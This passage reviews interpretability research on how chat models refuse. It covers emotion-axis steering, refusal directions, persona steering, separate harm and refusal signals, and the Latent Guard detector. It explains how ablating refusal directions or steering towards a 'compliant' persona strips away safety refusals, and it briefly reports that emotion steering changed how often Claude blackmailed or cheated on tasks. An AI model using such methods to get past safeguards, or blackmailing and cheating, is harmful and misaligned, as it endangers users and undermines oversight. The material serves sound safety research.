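The researchers also looked for the neurons whose output most strongly promotes refusal words, as the GPT-2 study had done for toxic words. Switching off the top 50 lowered refusals by about 2%, and switching off the top 500 by about 5%. Switching off random neurons changed refusals by at most 0.5%. The selected neurons contribute to refusal, but most of it evidently depends on something else.

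### Feeling or vocabulary?

The experiments show that moving activations along the arousal axis changes refusal, but not that anything like a feeling, or even the emotional tone of the text, is responsible. Steering towards unpleasantness and steering towards high arousal both made Llama's writing more arousing, but on XSTest, steering towards unpleasantness raised refusals while steering towards high arousal generally lowered them. The arousal of the text therefore can't determine refusal.

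Tone is also hard to separate from vocabulary because a typical refusal sounds subdued and regretful. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is close in tone to remorse and disappointment, which are among the lowest emotions on Llama's arousal scale. A direction that makes the model's writing more regretful could make refusals more likely simply because refusals are written that way.

Vocabulary does not explain all of these effects, however. The arousal axis also affected sycophancy, measured as how often a model's answer to a multiple-choice question matched the user's stated opinion. On questions about politics, lowering arousal reduced the match rate from 78% to 61%, and raising arousal increased it to 84%. Words like "sorry" and "can't" have no obvious role when the model is choosing between set options. Perhaps the axis partly tracks a tendency to go along with the user. Sun and colleagues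 mention planning and attention as other possible mechanisms.

An experiment could test whether refusal vocabulary explains the effect of arousal steering on refusal by telling the model to answer "1" if it will help and "2" if it won't, with the meanings of the numbers swapped in half the trials. If steering still changed how often the model declined, refusal vocabulary could not be the reason. A second experiment could train a model to decline cheerfully, for example with "Happy to help with something else!", and check whether raising arousal still reduced its refusals.

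### Whole emotions have the opposite effect

The researchers also steered Llama with six of the original emotion vectors instead of the two axes. All six raised the refusal rate on HarmBench above the 86.5% measured without steering.

| Emotion added | Llama's rating: valence | Llama's rating: arousal | Refusals at strength 0.10 | Refusals at strength 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −0.67 | 0.87 | 93.5% | 97.5% |
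| Disgust | −0.80 | 0.73 | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| Fear | −0.70 | 0.80 | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| Sadness | −0.80 | −0.60 | 93.0% | 98.5% |
| Joy | 0.90 | 0.87 | 91.5% | 95.5% |
| Excitement | 0.87 | 0.93 | 90.5% | 93.8% |

The paper attributes the strong effects of anger and disgust to their combination of arousal and valence. This could explain the results for unpleasant emotions if the effect of unpleasantness outweighs that of arousal. But joy and excitement are pleasant and arousing, so they should have lowered refusals if only valence and arousal mattered.

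The likely reason is that the researchers subtracted the average emotion vector when they constructed the axes. Every emotion vector is a difference from neutral text, so all 27 may share a component for emotional text in general, which this subtraction would remove. Suppose that, in a toy model, joy is (1, 1, 5) and sadness is (−1, −1, 5), where the third number represents being emotional at all. Subtracting their average, (0, 0, 5), leaves (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0). Axes derived from these have 0 as their third number, so steering along them leaves that component unchanged, while steering with the whole joy vector adds 5 to it. If emotional text in general makes Llama more likely to refuse, all six vectors would raise refusals, whatever their arousal.

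Sun and colleagues also measured an angle of 86.5° between the valence-arousal plane and the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found, where 90° would mean no overlap. On HarmBench, steering against the refusal direction at a strength of 0.30 lowered refusals to 2%, compared with 59% for raising arousal at the same strength. The two axes therefore seem to be a secondary influence on refusal.

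### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

At about the same time, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar structure in a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). They had Claude write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the story had to convey the emotion through things like actions and dialogue, according to *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026). The Anthropic researchers averaged Claude's activations over the stories for each emotion, subtracted the average for the other emotions, and removed the main patterns of variation found in neutral dialogues.

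*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarises the results. Similar emotions had similar vectors, and the main axes of variation approximated valence and arousal. Claude also represented the current speaker's emotion separately from the other person's. Steering with the vectors changed Claude's preferences and how often it misbehaved, including how often it blackmailed or cheated on tasks. The Anthropic team calls these representations "functional emotions" and does not claim that Claude feels anything.

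The two studies used different models, texts and methods but found much the same two axes, so they support each other on geometry. They don't support each other in the same way on refusal, because blackmail and cheating are things a model does on its own initiative. An emotion that makes a model more likely to blackmail someone need not change how likely it is to decline a request.

The vectors in both studies may reflect only which words tend to occur together. Barenholtz tested this with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that record which words each word tends to appear near in a large body of text. They have no layers and ignore word order. Barenholtz took stories that another researcher had generated with Anthropic's prompt for 12 emotions and averaged the vectors of the words in each story. These averages identified the right emotion 41 to 51% of the time, compared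 with 8% for guessing. The method can work because a story about grief that never mentions grief still contains words like those in other stories about grief.

The result was similar for GoEmotions, the dataset used for the axes in Llama. Averaged word vectors ranked a comment with a given emotion above one without it about 80% of the time, and removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered this by only about one percentage point. Emotion vectors in a model, or a correlation of 0.71 with human valence ratings, could therefore appear even if the model had learned little more than word associations. Barenholtz notes that this test does not apply to the steering results or to certain scenarios in which the Anthropic team varied one quantity and kept the wording almost constant.

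An offensiveness probe should have to pass the same check. If averaged word vectors predicted people's ratings of a text as well as the model's activations did, the probe would show only that the model has information about which words are rude.

### The puzzle for swear words

Sun and colleagues did not test offensive language, so any conclusion about it is an inference from their results. People rate taboo words as unpleasant and highly arousing. If a swear word moved Llama's activations the way these ratings suggest, its unpleasantness should make refusal more likely, at least on requests like those in XSTest, while its arousal should make refusal less likely. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

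The simplest explanation is that swear words may not score as arousing on Llama's arousal axis. The axis has a correlation of only 0.23 with human ratings, so it must misplace many words. The researchers saw a similar mismatch when they put upsetting sentences, such as "Your family home was consumed in a fire", before requests. Most people would find that sentence alarming, but all 15 such sentences moved Llama's activations towards lower arousal as well as lower valence. The largest shift coincided with a 30% increase in refusals.

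A swear word's effect on refusal might also depend more on the specific emotion it conveys than on its valence and arousal. Hostile swearing presumably moves Llama's activations closer to its vectors for anger and disgust, both of which raised refusals despite their high arousal.

Evidence from ordinary prompts fits either idea. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put first-person statements of distress, which they define as unpleasant and highly activated, before otherwise unchanged requests. The share of harmless requests that got no real answer rose from 18.2% to 21.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.7% to 22.9% in Qwen3-8B. If arousal steering predicted the effect of arousing prompts, the arousal in these statements should have counteracted this increase. Some of these failures were replies that comforted the user and ignored the question, rather than refusals on safety grounds.

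Miao and colleagues also measured how distress shifted a set of refusal-related features. Reversing the average shift undid about a quarter of the increase in Qwen3-8B and a sixth of the much smaller increase in Llama. Reversing a shift in random features undid about a tenth in Qwen3-8B and nothing in Llama. Most of the effect of distress on these replies must therefore have come from changes their method did not capture.

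A swear word in a prompt also expresses the user's emotion, whereas the steering experiments changed the activations at every token, including those of the model's own reply. If Llama represents the two speakers' emotions separately, as Claude seems to, it could represent the user as angry and still answer in a subdued, apologetic tone. "Why the fuck won't my bread rise?" might then raise the arousal it represents for the user and lower the arousal it represents for its reply, and only the reply's arousal might affect refusal.

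Researchers could test these possibilities with the taboo words from the 17-country study. They would add each word to a set of harmless requests and record Llama's readings along both axes at the word, at the end of the user's message and during the reply. For requests that Llama refuses only when the word is added, they would then restore the readings to what they were without it, first in the user's message and then in the reply. If the refusals persisted in both cases, the taboo words would have to be causing them through something other than these two axes.

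## The refusal direction, and refusals of different kinds

Valence and arousal seem to be secondary influences on refusal. The refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues found by comparing models' activations on harmful and harmless requests, has a much stronger influence. If offensive words make models refuse, they may do so by increasing activation along this direction. Whether that would count as offensiveness causing refusal depends on what the direction represents, and on whether the same internal mechanism makes a model refuse to write hate speech and refuse to help with a burglary.

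### Harmful requests against harmless ones

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful instructions from safety-testing collections and on 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general-purpose set. They did this at every layer and at each template token after the user's message, then used separate prompts to pick the candidate direction that controlled refusal best while changing other behaviour least.

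The models normally refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions. With the direction ablated, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers instead. A separate classifier checked the answers for unsafe content, so garbled replies can't explain the whole drop in refusals.

Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B normally gives a list. With the direction added, it refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

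### What else separates the two sets

Harmful and harmless instructions differ in much more than whether a model refuses them. One harmful example asks for a defamatory article about a president's heroin addiction. It differs from the yoga request in its topic, its use of words like "defamatory", the harm that complying would do, and the kind of reply it leads to. The refusal direction will reflect whatever most of the harmful instructions have in common, which may include offensive vocabulary.

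The researchers chose the candidate direction by its effect on refusal, so it very likely contains something that controls refusal, but it could also contain other properties. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does, and accept that it could represent harm or danger.

The yoga reply fits either possibility. If the direction represents danger, adding it could have made Gemma treat yoga as dangerous and refuse for that reason. If it represents only the decision to refuse, Gemma would have started with "I am unable to" and then needed to finish the sentence with a reason, and danger is a common one. Harmfulness and refusal are different things inside a model, since other researchers have found separate signals for them, as Khindkar and Povarova (2026) note in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*.

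### Refusals that have nothing to do with harm

Researchers can reduce the confound by matching the prompts. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of four prompts with the same topic and form. In a set about finding a phone number, for instance, one prompt might name a person who doesn't exist and another a real person whose number is private. The other two are versions of these that the model should answer. (*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) matches prompts even more closely, by changing single words.)

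Subtracting the model's activations on the answerable versions of the prompts gives one direction for refusals due to missing knowledge and another for refusals on safety grounds. In six models, the cosine similarity between the two directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79. Asking about a person who doesn't exist harms nobody, so harmfulness can't explain what the directions share. The shared part more likely represents refusal itself, or the fact that the model can't do what the user asked.

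Evidence for this comes from the words that the directions promote. In a version of Llama-3-8B, the part that the directions share raised the scores of "sorry" and "regret" and lowered those of "yes" and "sure". The difference between the directions separated words like "illegal" and "privacy" from words like "presently", and this difference became prominent only in the last layers. Son and colleagues conclude that a model first selects refusal and then specifies the grounds.

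Their results don't fit this account perfectly. A classifier trained on safety refusals recognised knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This gap was already present in early layers, so the two kinds of refusal must differ long before the grounds for refusal affect the vocabulary.

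The researchers also report that each direction has 0.92 to 0.95 of its length along the shared component, which sounds like more overlap than it is. If two directions have a cosine similarity of *c*, each has this share of its length along the line halfway between them:

share = √((1 + *c*) / 2)

For two perpendicular directions, which have nothing in common, *c* is 0 and the share is still 0.71.

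### Eleven kinds of refusal

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison and is the only one of these studies with a separate direction for hate speech. It uses 11 kinds of requests from four benchmarks. Seven concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice that the model isn't qualified to give. The other four are requests that are incomplete, are ambiguous, need abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a human being.

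For each kind of refusal, they computed a direction as the difference in mean activations between 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 benign ones. They did this in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, then steered each model with each direction.

The paper describes the cosine similarities between the 11 directions as typically 0.4 to 0.6, but in its full table for Gemma only 18 of the 55 pairs fall in that range, while 26 are more similar and 11 less. Directions from different samples of the same kind of request had similarities of about 0.97 to 0.99, so the differences between kinds aren't just noise. The table below shows how similar each direction is to the hate-speech direction, and how many benign prompts Gemma refused when steered with each one at two moderate strengths.

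| Source of the direction | Similarity to hate speech | Benign prompts refused, strength 30 | Strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 1.00 | 65% | 100% |
| Help with crimes | 0.92 | 66% | 100% |
| Requests with safety concerns | 0.88 | 56% | 96% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.86 | 60% | 99% |
| Unqualified advice | 0.75 | 82% | 100% |
| General unsafe requests | 0.70 | 59% | 99% |
| Over-refusal test set | 0.61 | 65% | 96% |
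| Ambiguous requests | 0.56 | 40% | 71% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.50 | 38% | 69% |
| Treating the model as human | 0.42 | 38% | 66% |
| Incomplete requests | 0.42 | 38% | 47% |

The hate-speech direction is very similar to the one for help with crimes, so it seems to represent mostly what the two kinds of request have in common, such as being unacceptable or leading to a refusal. If it mainly represented offensiveness, this similarity would be surprising, because a question about counterfeiting money needn't contain an offensive word.

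Part of the similarity may also come from the benign prompts, which the researchers drew from the same pool for both directions. Anything unusual about that pool would affect both directions. An experimenter could isolate what is specific to hate speech by subtracting the average for refused requests about crimes instead of the average for benign prompts.

### Similar refusal rates, different reasons

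At the strengths used in the main results, steering with the hate-speech direction made Gemma and Llama refuse all 100 harmful and all 100 benign test prompts. Qwen refused 97% of the harmful prompts and all of the benign ones. The researchers had chosen the prompts so that each rate was 50% without steering. Most of the other directions had nearly the same effect. The clearest exception was the incomplete-requests direction, which left Qwen's refusal rates at 50% and 47%.

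From this, Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as a single control knob for refusal. But once a model refuses everything, differences between directions can no longer show. At moderate strengths, as the table shows, the safety directions made Gemma refuse considerably more benign prompts than the others did. (The starting rates for that comparison are unclear. The paper gives them as 50%, but at the weakest strength Gemma refused only 20 to 29% of benign prompts.)

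The directions differed more in the reasons the model gave. A language model sorted the reasons in 25 steered replies per direction. When Gemma was steered with the direction for requests that treat the model as human, all of its replies cited its limitations as an AI. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of its replies treated the request as unclear. Asked how to steal from an old lady, for example, Gemma answered "I'm not sure what you mean". With the hate-speech direction, 72% cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in the other two models, where safety was the most common reason for nine of the 11 directions in Llama and eight in Qwen.

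The paper's example for the hate-speech direction is a reply to "Why did you hit me?" The model apologised and gave a general moral reason, that violence is never the answer, without mentioning insults or prejudice. This again suggests that little in the direction is specific to hate speech.

The reasons could have come from the topics of the prompts rather than from the kind of refusal. To test this, the researchers had a language model rewrite prompts to invite a different kind of refusal on the same topic, then built new directions from the rewritten prompts. When they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, the new direction made Gemma cite its limitations in 26 of 50 refusals, compared with 6 without steering. Three rewritings towards safety produced small increases, from 26 to between 30 and 33, and the other two had no clear effect. Topic therefore can't be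 the whole explanation, though the evidence is uneven.

Khindkar and Povarova changed the reason for a refusal while the model kept refusing. They took ten prompts asking Gemma-2-9B about its hidden instructions, which it normally declined or evaded, and added a direction derived from harmful requests. Gemma still refused more than 80% of them, but words and phrases typical of safety refusals rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same size produced at most 2.2. When asked for its safety guidelines with the harmful-request direction added, Gemma said it couldn't provide information "that could be used to harm others". Their word list includes "I cannot provide", so some of the increase reflects more formulaic refusals rather than more talk of harm.

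### Removing the hate-speech direction

If refusals of hate speech depend on the hate-speech direction, ablating it should stop them. Joad and colleagues ablated each direction and tested the models on more than 200 prompts that the models had previously refused, covering all 11 kinds. The table shows the percentage of these refusals that disappeared.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
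|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| General unsafe requests | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| "Mixed sources" in the main results | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |
| Mixed sources, average of five samples | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| Filtered set from one dataset | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |

In the paper's main results, directions from a single category have a weak effect, while a direction described as an even mix of all 11 categories has a strong one. The appendix shows that the high figures are each model's best result from several ways of choosing prompts. For Qwen, the best direction came from a filtered set of prompts from a single dataset. An even mix did much worse on average, and in Qwen its results ranged from 17 to 64% depending on which prompts the researchers sampled.

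The particular choice of prompts seems to matter more than how many kinds of refusal they cover. The filtered set did better than the average mix in all three models, so mixing the sources can't be what mattered most. The direction for general unsafe requests had little effect, even though it came from the same dataset as the filtered set.

Another experiment in the paper gives more reason to doubt that the weak result for hate speech reflects a separate mechanism. The researchers ablated one general safety direction and tested each kind of refusal separately. Gemma's refusal rate for hate speech prompts fell from 100% to 0%. After ablation, Llama refused 2% of the same prompts and Qwen 11%, but the researchers had chosen the prompts based on Gemma's behaviour and don't report the other models' refusal rates before ablation. Gemma still refused 34 to 45% of the requests in the four categories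 unrelated to safety.

This agrees well with the 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues. A single direction can control most refusals of unsafe requests, including hate speech, but averaging over 32 requests for hate speech is an unreliable way to find it. They used four times as many prompts and chose from many candidate directions by measuring each one's effect on refusal.

Adding the hate-speech direction made Gemma refuse everything, but removing it did almost nothing. A toy model shows how both can happen. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the model refuses only when the first is above 1. The second tracks topic. The hate-speech direction is (0.8, 0.6), a mixture of the two.

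| | Before | After | Refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompt, add 10 × the direction | (0, 0) | (8, 6) | now yes |
| Hateful prompt, ablate the direction | (5, 0) | (1.8, −2.4) | still yes |

Ablation removes only 3.2 of the 5 units that cause the refusal, and the remaining 1.8 are enough to cause it. Steering can work even with a poor direction, because adding enough of that direction also adds enough of the component that controls refusal. In this toy model, only that component affects refusal, and the component specific to hate speech has no effect. A model that refuses when someone adds a hate-speech direction therefore needn't have a representation of hatefulness that causes refusal.

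### Shared and specific features

Joad and colleagues attribute the similar effects of steering to a core of sparse autoencoder features that all 11 kinds of refusal share. In three layers of Gemma, they ranked 16,384 features for each kind of refusal by how much more often each feature was active before correct refusals than before helpful answers, and kept the top 1,000. They report that 878 to 893 features, depending on the layer, appear in all 11 lists.

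These numbers can't be right. In the last of the three layers, the paper reports a core of 882 features common to all 11 lists, but its own table shows that two of the lists share only 731, so the core can't be larger than that. The lists are also very long, with 1,000 features each, while Khindkar and Povarova report that an average of about 91 features are active at once in the middle layer. Many of the 1,000 may therefore hardly differ between refusals and answers, and having the same irrelevant features in every list would inflate the overlap.

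Steering with only the top ten features for each kind of refusal gives better evidence that refusal depends on a few features. When steered with the ten hate speech features, Gemma refused all of the harmful prompts and 93% of the benign ones at the highest strength, while random features had much weaker effects.

Some features do look specific to one kind of request. For example, GPT-4 labelled one from the hate-speech prompts as responding to requests for harassment that ridicules someone. But its labels depend on which examples it sees. It linked another feature to hate speech and defamation when shown examples from the combined data, but to requests for unsupported media when shown prompts that go beyond the model's abilities.

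Removing features tests more directly whether different kinds of refusal depend on different features. Khindkar and Povarova removed 250 features that were more active for harmful requests than for neutral questions. Gemma's refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 55%, but it still refused every question about its hidden instructions. When they instead removed 250 features associated with those questions, Gemma refused 35% of the questions and 95% of the harmful requests.

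The second result is weaker than it looks. A language model judged the replies to questions about hidden instructions. By its count, outright refusals fell only from 65% to 40%, while evasive replies rose from 35% to 50%. Gemma mostly became less formulaic and was hardly more forthcoming. The experiment also used only about 20 prompts of each kind, so a single reply changes a rate by about five points. It still suggests that refusals of harmful requests partly depend on features that aren't necessary for other refusals.

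### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until adding it caused refusals and ablating it prevented them while leaving answers to harmless requests mostly unchanged. The resulting directions had fewer side effects. Ablating the difference-in-means direction lowered Gemma-2-9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8. Ablating the optimised direction lowered it only to 56.7. The difference-in-means direction therefore seems to contain more than refusal.

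They then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. A concept cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions *b* with weights *λ* that are zero or positive, and not all zero:

*r* = *λ*₁*b*₁ + *λ*₂*b*₂ + … + *λₙbₙ*

If *b*₁ points north and *b*₂ points east, the cone contains north, east and every direction between them. In a refusal cone, every direction should control refusal. The researchers found such cones with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As they added dimensions, more of the directions they sampled from the cones controlled refusal poorly, especially in small models.

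A cone doesn't by itself show that refusal has several causes, because perpendicular directions can each affect refusal by partly overlapping with a single direction that matters. For example, north and east are perpendicular, but both are 45° from northeast, so moving north or east would have some effect even if only northeast mattered. This explanation is less plausible for cones with more dimensions, because five perpendicular directions can't all be close to the same direction. If they were equally close to it, each would have a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with it, and ablating one would remove a fifth of the component that matters.

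Perpendicular directions can also influence each other as the model runs. Suppose an activation is (4, 2), and the next layer adds half of the first number to the second. The second number becomes 2 + 2 = 4. If an experimenter ablates the first direction before that layer, the activation becomes (0, 2) and the second number stays at 2, half of what it would have been. In real models, Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating either the difference-in-means direction or an optimised direction perpendicular to it lowered the reading along the other in later layers.

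They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change the other's cosine similarity with the activations at any layer. They found several directions that approximately met this criterion and still affected refusal more than random directions did. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together had a larger effect, which would be unlikely if they were all versions of the same mechanism.

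The search selects for directions that can change refusal, whether or not ordinary prompts affect them. The researchers showed that specially optimised strings of text can lower the activation along one of the independent directions, but those strings are nothing like normal requests. Swear words might not affect that direction.

Given these results, emotion could still affect refusal through the refusal direction in Llama, even though the valence-arousal plane is almost perpendicular to that direction. Likewise, an offensiveness direction could be perpendicular to the refusal direction and still increase activation along it a few layers later.

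### Refusal depends on the persona

A chat model normally has the persona of a helpful assistant, but instructions or steering can change that persona. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B towards a "compliant" persona and gave them 313 harmful requests. Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%.

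An automatic classifier labelled 42% of Llama's steered replies harmful and 56% "degenerate", which typically means incoherent or off-topic. Its steered replies to 50 harmless questions all remained coherent, so steering did not make the model incoherent in general.

Zhong and Li argue that the persona acts as a gate that determines whether the model expresses a refusal it has already computed. They added the persona direction in one layer, then ablated it two layers later. This restored refusals to 85.9% in Llama and 75.7% in Qwen, compared with 1.6% and 32.3% when they ablated a random direction. The persona must therefore have much of its effect in the layers after that point. Ablating the direction in the same layer where they added it restored Llama's refusals to 96.8%, while ablating a random direction did not, but this result is less informative because the ablation mostly undoes the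 steering.

It's less clear that the direction represents a persona rather than another form of refusal. The researchers found it by comparing instructions to answer fully with instructions to be evasive, some of which explicitly told the model to refuse. They note that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction for harmful requests is only −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. That doesn't rule out another form of refusal, because some pairs of the 11 directions that Joad and colleagues built from different kinds of refusal are no more similar.

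A persona can also change the effect of steering with a fixed direction. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes steering a model along the same direction, at the same strength, under two personas. Without steering, the model complied with no harmful requests when prompted with an evil persona. With steering, it complied with 95% under that persona and 45% as the default assistant. Steering also made the evil persona's replies more evil, even on questions with nothing to refuse. The assistant's replies stayed at the bottom of the evilness scale, so the direction seems to amplify whichever persona is active.

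The effect of a swear word on refusal might depend on the persona in the same way. A model told to act as a strict teacher could refuse a request containing a swear word but answer the same request when told to act as a drinking companion, even if it represented the word as equally offensive in both roles. An experimenter would therefore need to keep the instructions fixed when measuring how offensive words affect refusal, and repeat the test under several personas.

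## Judging a request harmful and refusing it as two signals

The refusal direction could represent harm, the decision to refuse, or a mixture of the two. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that chat models have separate signals for harm and refusal. If they are right, an offensive word could lead to refusal either by making the model represent the request as harmful or by triggering refusal while the model still represents the request as harmless.

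### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt. For "How do I make a cake?", the first is the question mark and the second is a template marker that is the same for every request. They chose these positions because models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the instruction were missing, which suggests that refusal partly forms at those tokens.

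Models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so ordinary examples can't show whether an activation reflects the request's harmfulness or the model's refusal. The researchers therefore used harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. They averaged the activations for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones, then checked which average the activations for the mishandled requests were closer to.

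| Mishandled request | Closer to, at the end of the instruction | Closer to, at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | refused harmful requests | accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | accepted harmless requests | refused harmful requests |

Activations at the end of the instruction tend to group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the prompt tend to group by whether the model refuses.

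Mishandled requests are unusual, however. A harmful request that a model accepts may be less blatant than most, for example. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, got around this by comparing models with each other. They computed a harm score from each model's activations and looked at requests that one model in a pair refused and the other answered. Suppose model A's score ranks A's refusals above B's in 70% of comparisons, and B's score ranks B's refusals above A's in 60%. The researchers add these and subtract 1:

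0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3

If both models gave every request the same score, the figures would be 70% and 30%, and the result would be 0. A positive result means the scores follow each model's own decisions. The median across pairs of models was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the prompt. For comparison, the result was 0.45 when using the probability that a model's reply starts with a typical refusal word. The signal at the end of the instruction is therefore nearly independent of each model's own decisions.

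### Two directions that both cause refusal

Zhao and colleagues defined the harmfulness direction as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the instruction. The refusal direction comes from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of around 0.1. Later studies found similarly low values. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports 0.16 for the reasoning model GPT-OSS. In a multilingual model, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a similarity of at most 0.10 between the harm direction and the change in activations that accompanies refusal.

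A low cosine similarity between two directions doesn't prove that they represent different things. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) compared two ways of reading activations from the same prompts at the same layer in four small chat models. One took each activation dimension's highest value across the prompt's tokens, and the other used only the last token. The resulting directions were 73° apart (a cosine similarity of about 0.3), but each separated harmful from harmless prompts very well when applied to activations read the other way.

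Steering with either direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so those refusals also don't distinguish the two. The researchers needed a task in which judging a request harmful and tending to refuse it would lead to different answers.

### The reply inversion test

They solved this by putting the request inside a question about harm. For example, the prompt says that a user wants to make a cake and asks whether this could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. The correct answer for a harmful request is therefore a word that normally begins a helpful reply, while the correct answer for a harmless one is closer to a refusal.

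If the harmfulness direction only encouraged refusal, adding it should favour "No". If it makes the request look harmful, adding it should favour "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

| The user wants to make | Without steering | Steering with harmfulness | Adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

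Adding the harmfulness direction generally changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does more than promote refusal words, since it moved the answer away from "No".

The test provides weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion that adding the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of the cake unchanged. Adding the same direction changed the answer about the bomb from "Certainly" to "No", presumably without making the model judge bombs safe. More likely, the direction makes "No" and similar words more probable whatever the question. If so, the answer about the cake would have stayed "No" even if the direction had also made the model judge the cake slightly harmful. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would avoid this problem.

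A reader of the researchers' online summary raised a related objection. The summary plotted the share of "No" answers as a "refusal rate", but answering "No" to a question isn't refusing to answer it. The reader argued that if the refusal direction produced mostly "No" answers, it hadn't caused real refusals, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal.

The researchers confirmed that the plot showed "No" answers. They said the term "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, which is to bring out words that mean refusal in a given context. When someone asks for bomb instructions, those words might be "Sorry, I cannot", and when the prompt allows only two answers, the word is "No". They accepted that this may be a shallower mechanism than deciding to decline, and said it was an open question whether models have a concept of declining or only a habit of producing certain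 words. They expected a mixture of real refusals and answers similar to "No" if the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No" were removed.

This fits the evidence that refusal depends partly on vocabulary. It also means that experiments on offensive words should measure the harm judgment and refusal separately, because a word could change one without changing the other.

### Latent Guard

If a model recognises harm even when it fails to refuse, its activations could serve as an alarm. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard on this idea. At each layer, it compares the activation *x* at the end of the instruction with the average for harmful requests, *h*, and the average for harmless ones, *s*. It then averages the difference over all layers:

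score = mean over layers of [cos(*x*, *h*) − cos(*x*, *s*)]

Here cos is cosine similarity, and the detector flags a request if the score is zero or higher. In a toy model with one layer, where *h* is (3, 4), *s* is (4, −3) and *x* is (4, 3), the score is 0.96 − 0.28 = 0.68, so the detector flags the request.

The researchers tested Latent Guard on harmful requests that had got past the model's safety training. In Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of requests that used persuasion, such as a legitimate-sounding reason for wanting the information. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, correctly classified only 17.8%. Latent Guard also still worked after the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests.

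Accuracy on harmful requests alone can be misleading, because a detector can raise it by flagging more of everything. Mishra and colleagues therefore compared detectors at the same false-alarm rate. They used 2,248 requests reworded to resemble the wrong class, such as harmful requests in persuasive language and harmless ones with a few alarming words. For each of 15 models, they set every detector to flag the same share of harmless requests as the model itself refused, typically about 4.5%.

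The table shows the median share of harmful requests that each method caught. It also gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Latent Guard and the linear probe used activations from the end of the instruction except where noted.

| Method | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | n/a | 32% |
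| Latent Guard, original version | 0.62 | 23% |
| Latent Guard, 2,000 training examples per class | 0.65 | 24% |
| Linear probe, same examples | 0.81 | 32% |
| Word counts, same examples | 0.75 | 24% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier, same examples | 0.79 | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 40% |
| Latent Guard, original version, end of the prompt | 0.78 | 44% |

The original Latent Guard caught fewer harmful requests than the models' own refusals did. It also ranked requests less accurately than a classifier that only counts words and pairs of words. Persuasive wording lowered its accuracy in all 15 models, although handling such wording had seemed to be its strength. Llama Guard 3 did better than Latent Guard on the persuasive requests too.

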